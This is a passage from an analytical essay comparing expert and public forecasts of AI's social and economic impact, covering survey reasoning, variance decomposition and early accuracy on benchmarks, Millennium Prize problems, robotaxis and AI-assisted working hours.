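The written reasons for the Technological Richter Scale forecasts are better evidence than the numbers of how people think. Many panelists with high forecasts reasoned from capability to impact, which is close to strong determinism. They argued that AI adds to human intelligence and will eventually surpass it, so no earlier invention is a fair comparison. Several expected AI to speed up its own improvement. One thought AI would belong at Level 9 because it might force societies to adopt a new economic model, much as the Industrial Revolution had helped to bring in capitalism.

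Other panelists focused on how society adopts AI and still reached high forecasts. They noted that people were adopting AI faster than they had adopted earlier technologies. Many argued that society had yet to use much of what existing AI could already do, so even slow, steady growth would be enough to reach Level 8 by 2040.

Panelists with low forecasts wrote mostly about bottlenecks. An expert compared the economy to world shipping: if trade grew dramatically, a hold-up in the Suez or Panama Canal would become much more expensive. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work on a project ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The project then takes

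0.8 ÷ 10 + 0.2 = 28%

of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster, not ten. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project could never be more than five times faster. The remaining 20% might be a clinical trial, a planning hearing or a meeting that nobody wants to skip.

Others cited earlier technologies. One panelist recalled that electronics changed only some 15 years after the invention of the integrated circuit, and that computers needed roughly a quarter of a century to make their mark. By the same account, the World Wide Web came 15 years after the internet, and daily life changed 10 or 15 years after that. Some added that AI could reach the highest levels of the scale only if political, economic, legal and cultural structures also changed, which is close to the constructivist view. Another panelist doubted that the average person would find much worth buying beyond better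 games, cheaper goods and a robot to clean the house.

Panelists also raised resistance to AI in their answers to other questions. Those with low forecasts for driverless taxis cited differing state rules and strong unions in the cities where people take the most taxis. When asked about obstacles to adoption, some expected resistance to grow as people lost jobs. Others thought that soft social factors do little to stop adoption when the economic case is good. They argued that companies would adapt because "no one wants to be the next Kodak", and that worries about television and cars making people lazy hadn't stopped the spread of either.

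These arguments resemble the two positions in the hypothesis fairly closely, but they don't divide experts from the public. Murphy and colleagues sort the reasons by whether the forecast was high or low and mix the groups together. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2026 repeat doesn't compare the groups' reasons either. The public's million words of explanation would make a comparison possible, and Murphy and colleagues list more work on the written reasons as a next step.

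Counting how often each group mentions regulation or resistance would be misleading. People with low forecasts tend to write about obstacles, and low forecasts are more common among the public, so the public would mention more obstacles even if both groups thought in the same way. A fair comparison would use experts and members of the public who gave similar forecasts. Readers would sort their reasons into those about the technology and those about society, without knowing which group each person belonged to.

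### The same AI, different economies

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) comes closest to separating beliefs about how capable AI will become from beliefs about its effects. The survey covered 69 economists, 51 people from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the US economy both overall and under each scenario.

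The rapid scenario is much like LEAP's, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists forecast annual growth of 3.5% in this scenario, probably less than someone would expect from AI's capabilities alone. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. Experts as a whole expected growth of around 4%. They attributed about half of the fall in the labour force to AI, equivalent to around 10 million jobs.

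Karger and colleagues note that these large changes have historical precedents. The American economy grew at a similar rate after the Second World War, and a similar share of adults worked before women entered the workforce in large numbers. Twenty years of 3.5% annual growth would leave the economy about 21% larger than 2.5% growth would. That is a large difference, but far from the explosive growth in some economic models once machines can do both production and research.

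Karger and colleagues, like LEAP's researchers, reminded respondents in the instructions that adoption could lag behind capability, which may have encouraged caution. Still, when economists explained why their overall forecasts stayed close to past trends, they mentioned slow adoption, policy responses, possible infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. This suggests that experts do consider society in their reasoning.

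The median respondent in every group, including the public, forecast overall economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. If the public thought institutions would largely neutralise AI's effects, its forecast should have been closer to those baselines. But a general growth forecast is an imprecise measure of views about AI, because people may answer mainly from what they know about the economy.

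### Where experts disagree

Karger and colleagues also calculated how much of the disagreement about the economy comes from different views of AI progress. Their method, a variance decomposition, starts from the fact that one can split the total spread of forecasts into a part *between* scenarios and a part *within* them:

Total variance = variance between the scenario averages + average variance within the scenarios

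Suppose two hypothetical economists both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it. The first still expects 2% with it, because she thinks companies and regulators will absorb its effects. The second expects 6%. Their average forecast for the rapid scenario is 4%, two points above their average for the other scenarios.

Between scenarios: 0.2 × 0.8 × (4 − 2)² = 0.64

Within scenarios: 0.2 × (6 − 4)² + 0.8 × 0 = 0.80

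Total: 1.44

The part within scenarios, 56% of the total, exists only because the two economists disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Now suppose that they both expect 4% with rapid progress, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 30%. The part between scenarios is still 0.64 and the part within them is zero, so all the variance comes from not knowing how fast AI will advance. (Real respondents are also unsure what would happen in each scenario. That uncertainty adds to the variance within scenarios, and a further step separates it from disagreement between people.)

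Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about the effects of very capable AI, and less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. They contrast this with Cunningham (2025), who argued that the pace of progress was the main source. They also found that differences between groups were small compared with differences within each group.

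Experts disagree among themselves about how strongly society responds to capable machines, which counts against the idea that experts and the public have opposite theories of technology. Economists who have modelled AI's effects disagree just as much. In Karger and colleagues' literature review, Acemoglu (2024) estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points, or roughly 7 to 19 times as much. Much of the difference comes from which tasks they think companies could profitably automate, and how soon.

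The groups differed on policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a guaranteed job, whereas the public supported all three. Support for a basic income doesn't show which theory of technology someone holds, because people may favor it either out of faith that society can control what AI does or as a way to live with job losses they consider unavoidable.

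### Who believes in determinism?

The hypothesis also assumes that the public is less determinist than experts. The historian G. Pascal Zachary argues almost the reverse in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). He writes that constructivism is the standard view among scholars who study technology, but determinism is dominant nearly everywhere else, including among politicians and the computer scientists who build AI. He cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who observed about 25 years ago that most people outside this scholarship believe they have to "scramble to catch up" with developments beyond their control.

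Zachary's main example is a video lecture by Senator Bernie Sanders from October 2025. Sanders warned that AI and automation could destroy perhaps 100 million American jobs in ten years, and proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and public health insurance. Zachary thinks Sanders treats AI as an outside force and asks only how people should adapt. That seems slightly unfair, since Sanders also says that society can decide who benefits, which is compatible with weak determinism. Either way, Sanders doesn't take a constructivist view of the invention itself.

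Politicians' speeches and inventors' books are a reason not to assume that the public has constructivist instincts, though they can't show what the average American believes. If Zachary and Winner are right, computer scientists and the public are both determinists, and the difference between their forecasts must come from something else. But some experts are outspoken constructivists. Marina Gorbis, who runs the Institute for the Future, told Imagining the Digital Future that AI's effects depend less on technological innovations than on "policies and institutional arrangements".

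Belief in determinism can also help make a forecast come true. The article in Technology and Society recalls the letter of August 1939 in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might soon be possible and that Germany might be working on them. The United States built the bomb partly because Americans believed that somebody would and wanted to get there first, but Germany never made a sustained effort. Similarly, investors who think AI is certain to transform the economy may pay for the data centres that allow it to.

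O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers, among other things, whether advanced AI is inevitable. This question measures belief in determinism more directly than a forecast does, but it covers only the invention of AI. Researchers who consider advanced AI inevitable may still think that people could refuse to use it or restrict it to certain kinds of work. To test the hypothesis, a survey would need to ask both researchers and the public whether advanced AI is inevitable and, separately, whether its spread is inevitable.

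### What a direct test would measure

Researchers have so far tested the hypothesis only indirectly, and most of the results are unfavourable to it. A direct test would hold capability constant. Researchers could ask experts and the public to assume that a particular AI system goes on sale in 2030, such as one that does 80% of an accountant's tasks as reliably as an accountant and at a tenth of the cost. Both groups would then estimate what share of accounting firms will rely on it in 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2050. If the public's estimates are still much lower than the experts', different expectations about the technology can't be the reason. The estimates for later years would show whether people expect adoption to be delayed or refused.

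Researchers could also vary the obstacles. Some respondents would read that regulators have approved the system, others that clients trust it, and others that the accountants' professional body opposes it. If the public gives more weight to institutions than experts do, these details should change the public's forecasts more than the experts'.

The test would also need a measure of people's general beliefs about technology, taken well before they see any forecasts about AI. Respondents could say how far they agree that societies can choose not to use a technology that works, or that useful inventions spread regardless of the law. The researchers could then compare experts and members of the public who give the same answers. If their forecasts still differ as much as those of experts and the public overall, determinism and constructivism don't explain the gap. Asking about older inventions,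 such as nuclear power or supersonic airliners, would help check that the answers reflect a view of technology in general and not just an opinion of AI.

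## Which group has been closer so far

LEAP's researchers will never resolve the Technological Richter Scale question, so there will be no official answer on which group was right about 2040. Many of the panel's other forecasts can be checked, and a few can already be compared with events so far. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores for LEAP yet, but its published medians allow a rough comparison.

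| Forecast | Experts | Public | Latest value | Nearer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2030 | 20% | Similar or higher | Proofs of two problems, September and November 2026 | The public, if either |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40.7%, end of 2025 | Experts |
| Longest software task with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours, May 2026 | Probably experts by now |
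| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2027 | 7% | 5% | 0.27%, late 2024 | Undecided |
| US working hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2030 | 18% | 10% | 4.1%, November 2024 | Undecided |

The first three rows cover what AI can do, and the last two cover how much people use it. Usage is more direct evidence of whether AI will change society as much as electricity did.

### Two Millennium Prize problems in eleven weeks

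In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance by the end of 2030. AI did so about a year after the forecast.

The first problem solved was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof by one of its internal systems that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time (OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026)). The Clay Mathematics Institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system proved the two that amount to a disproof. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours. OpenAI had assigned them all six unsolved problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said "we didn't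 expect it to solve any".

Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's Claude model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and he wrote no conventional paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

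The maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, and two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

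LEAP's question is still open, however, because its resolution depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute as well as on the mathematics. Murphy and colleagues require a credible report from the institute that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI. The help counts as substantial only if a majority of five specialists agree that AI's contribution is original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". If the institute reports nothing, the answer is "No".

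Navier–Stokes should pass that test more easily than Riemann. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who coordinated OpenAI's agents did not contribute as subject experts. Credit is disputed because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, but they were using AI too. Specialists would find Riemann harder to judge, because nobody can know whether Alpöge would eventually have solved it without AI's help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

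The institute had not yet recognised the Riemann proof in late November, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). LEAP's 2027 forecast will resolve as "No" if the institute says nothing official during its two-year waiting period, though a "Yes" doesn't require it to award the prize. LEAP scores probabilities by squared error, so after a "No", an expert who said 10% for 2027 would receive a penalty of 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0. The penalty would be 0.81 if the institute reports a solution in time.

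Both groups were too doubtful about the mathematics itself. Stanford HAI reports that the public's forecast for 2030 was higher than the experts', while in LEAP's own report the two are roughly level, so if either group was closer, it was the public. Only a tenth of experts put the chance for 2027 above about 45%. A single proof could have been a 10% chance that happened to come up, but two famous problems in eleven weeks are harder to attribute to luck.

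The panelists' written reasons show that a background in mathematics helped little. One mathematician on the panel thought that the current generation of AI couldn't do this kind of creative work. Another expert quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that "we're very far away" from AI saying anything serious about the problems. Many panelists with high forecasts relied instead on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that the world would see it within a year or a year and a half. It took 20 months, and a rival company did it first, but his remark was a much better guide than the mathematician's judgement.

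### FrontierMath and software tasks

FrontierMath offers the clearest comparison because the forecast date has passed and the result is a number. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, put the best score at the end of 2025 at 40.7%. The experts' forecast of 31% was closer than the public's 27%, but it was still almost ten points too low, a miss more than twice the difference between the two groups. A Google model had already scored 29% in August 2025, exceeding the public's year-end forecast within weeks of the survey.

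The low and high values separate the groups more clearly. The typical expert gave a range of 23.3% to 41.3%, which just includes the result. The typical member of the public gave 20% to 35%, which doesn't. LEAP's rule for scoring such ranges charges 25%, 50% and 75% of the shortfall when the low, central and high values are too low. When they are too high, it charges 75%, 50% and 25% of the excess. Applied to the medians, it gives these penalties:

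Experts: 0.25 × 17.4 + 0.5 × 9.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 9.4

Public: 0.25 × 20.7 + 0.5 × 13.7 + 0.75 × 5.7 = 16.3

The public's penalty is about 1.7 times the experts'. (The researchers will score each person separately, so their averages will differ from these.)

The forecasts for METR's measure of software tasks are for the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. This was six minutes above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'. The record can only go up, so the experts become the closer group once any model passes 3 hours and 12 minutes, the midpoint between the two forecasts. This has very probably happened, because developers have released stronger models since May.

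The medians are only 24 minutes apart, so neither group can be much closer than the other. The forecasts for eight-hour tasks are a better test because the experts' median year is 2030 and the public's is 2037. The experts will be closer if a model reaches eight hours before the middle of 2033. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so even one doubling every five years would be fast enough.

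### Taxis and working hours

Neither adoption forecast in the table has reached its target date. The first driverless-taxi forecast is for trips in 2027. LEAP's starting figure of 0.27% is Waymo's roughly 36,000 paid rides a day in April 2025 divided by an estimated 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day nationwide. If total trips stayed at that level, the public's 5% would mean about 680,000 driverless rides a day, 19 times Waymo's April 2025 figure, and the experts' 7% would mean about 950,000, or 26 times that figure.

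That is a lot of growth in two years. The panelist who extrapolated from Waymo's plans, assuming growth of 2.3 times a year, got 18% of trips by the end of 2030 but only 1.4% by the end of 2027. If the company follows that path, the public's forecast will be closer than the experts' for 2027 (5% against the experts' 7%), and the experts' will be closer for 2030 (20% against the public's 12%). The superforecasters' forecast would be the closest of the three for 2027 (2%) and the furthest off for 2030 (8%), so the 2027 result would be a poor guide to which group will be closest in 2030.

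Working hours are harder to measure. LEAP will settle the question using a survey of American workers that gives a range, 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and the researchers take the midpoint. The range is five points wide, while the groups' forecasts for 2030 are eight points apart. The midpoint, 4.1%, is also well above the starting figure that panelists saw, which makes both forecasts easier to reach. From there, the share of hours would have to grow by about 16% a year to reach the public's 10% and 27% a year to reach the experts' 18%. If it grows faster than about 22% a year, the experts will be closer.

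### The AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

Another survey has already been through a full round of scoring, though it didn't include a sample of the public. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people it had reached mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were far more bullish than ESPAI's researchers. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

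| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
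| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

On FrontierMath, these forecasters did much better than LEAP's experts, who answered about half a year later and had more recent results. This was partly luck, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported FrontierMath score of 24%, while their survey was open. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that this score was already above the median earlier respondents had given for the end of the following year. Forecasts submitted after the announcement were much higher. LEAP's experts saw a lower starting figure, 19%, because they were forecasting scores from Epoch AI's own tests.

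The last two rows are about AI's effects outside the laboratory, and the forecasters did worse on them. They expected revenue to be about half the actual figure. The starting figure they saw was partly out of date, but this explains only some of the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but actual revenue reached $30.4 billion, about 4.8 times the starting figure.

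This is the best early evidence on adoption, and it supports high forecasts. People who were probably more bullish than LEAP's experts still underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, so the public's lower forecasts for working hours and investment look doubtful. But revenue is only a partial measure of adoption, because it can grow fivefold when a few companies use AI heavily, even if most people's working days barely change. The row about public concern is consistent with that possibility, since hardly more Americans named technology as the country's biggest problem at the end of 2025 than a year earlier.

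### From short-run results to 2040

In most of the capability results, forecasters underestimated AI progress. LEAP's experts and public both did so on FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize. Experts and superforecasters had done the same in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022. These results may not be separate evidence in favor of whoever gave the highest forecast.

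They aren't separate, though, because better general-purpose models raise scores on mathematics, software and research problems at the same time. Epoch AI points out that results on its five benchmarks are strongly correlated and may reflect one underlying capability. A standard formula gives the number of independent results that *n* equally correlated ones are worth:

Effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

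Five benchmark results are much weaker evidence than five unrelated forecasts. If forecasters' errors on the five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8, the results would be equivalent to 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2, independent ones. The real correlation must be lower than 1, since the AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench and underestimated it on Cybench. The Millennium Prize is an extreme case, because one report from the Clay institute before the end of 2027 would settle the forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040.

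Even a firm conclusion about capability would change a forecast of social impact only modestly. Suppose a reader is undecided between the experts' and the public's expectations of what AI will be able to do. She gives AI a 65% chance of reaching Level 8 by 2040 if the experts are right about capability and a 55% chance if the public is, so her overall forecast is 60%. Early results then persuade her that the experts are 80% likely to be right:

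0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 55% = 63%

She raises her forecast by three points. She would raise it more if she thought impact depended heavily on capability, but she can't determine from benchmark scores whether it does.

The AI Digest's results include a more direct test of whether short-run accuracy shows whose long-run forecasts to trust. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group gave higher benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. One year of results therefore couldn't show which group was right about the decades ahead.

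Forecasters who agree about the short run can also disagree about the long run. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected artificial general intelligence around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much progress towards it a high benchmark score indicates. If Erdil is right, a forecaster could predict every benchmark score perfectly and still be badly wrong about AI in 2040.

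Short-run accuracy can still show whether people's ranges are too narrow. The range between someone's low and high values should contain the result about half the time. If the public's ranges keep falling below the result, as on FrontierMath, its narrow ranges for 2030 deserve less trust. Because LEAP surveys the same people month after month, its results can also show whether a group corrects itself after a miss.

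Results for taxis, working hours and investment in 2027 will give each panelist a record on adoption as well as capability. The researchers could then compare the Technological Richter Scale forecasts of the people who did best on adoption with those of everybody else, which the AI Digest's survey was too short to allow. If the most accurate members of the public had given Level 8 or higher a chance close to the experts' average (63% in 2025 and 70% in 2026), that would support the experts' forecasts.

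Such a test would need some disappointing results as well as impressive ones. When AI advances quickly for several years, people who give high forecasts for everything will score well whether or not they understand what drives adoption. Questions on which AI falls short of expectations, as it did on SWE-bench in 2025, help distinguish them from good forecasters.
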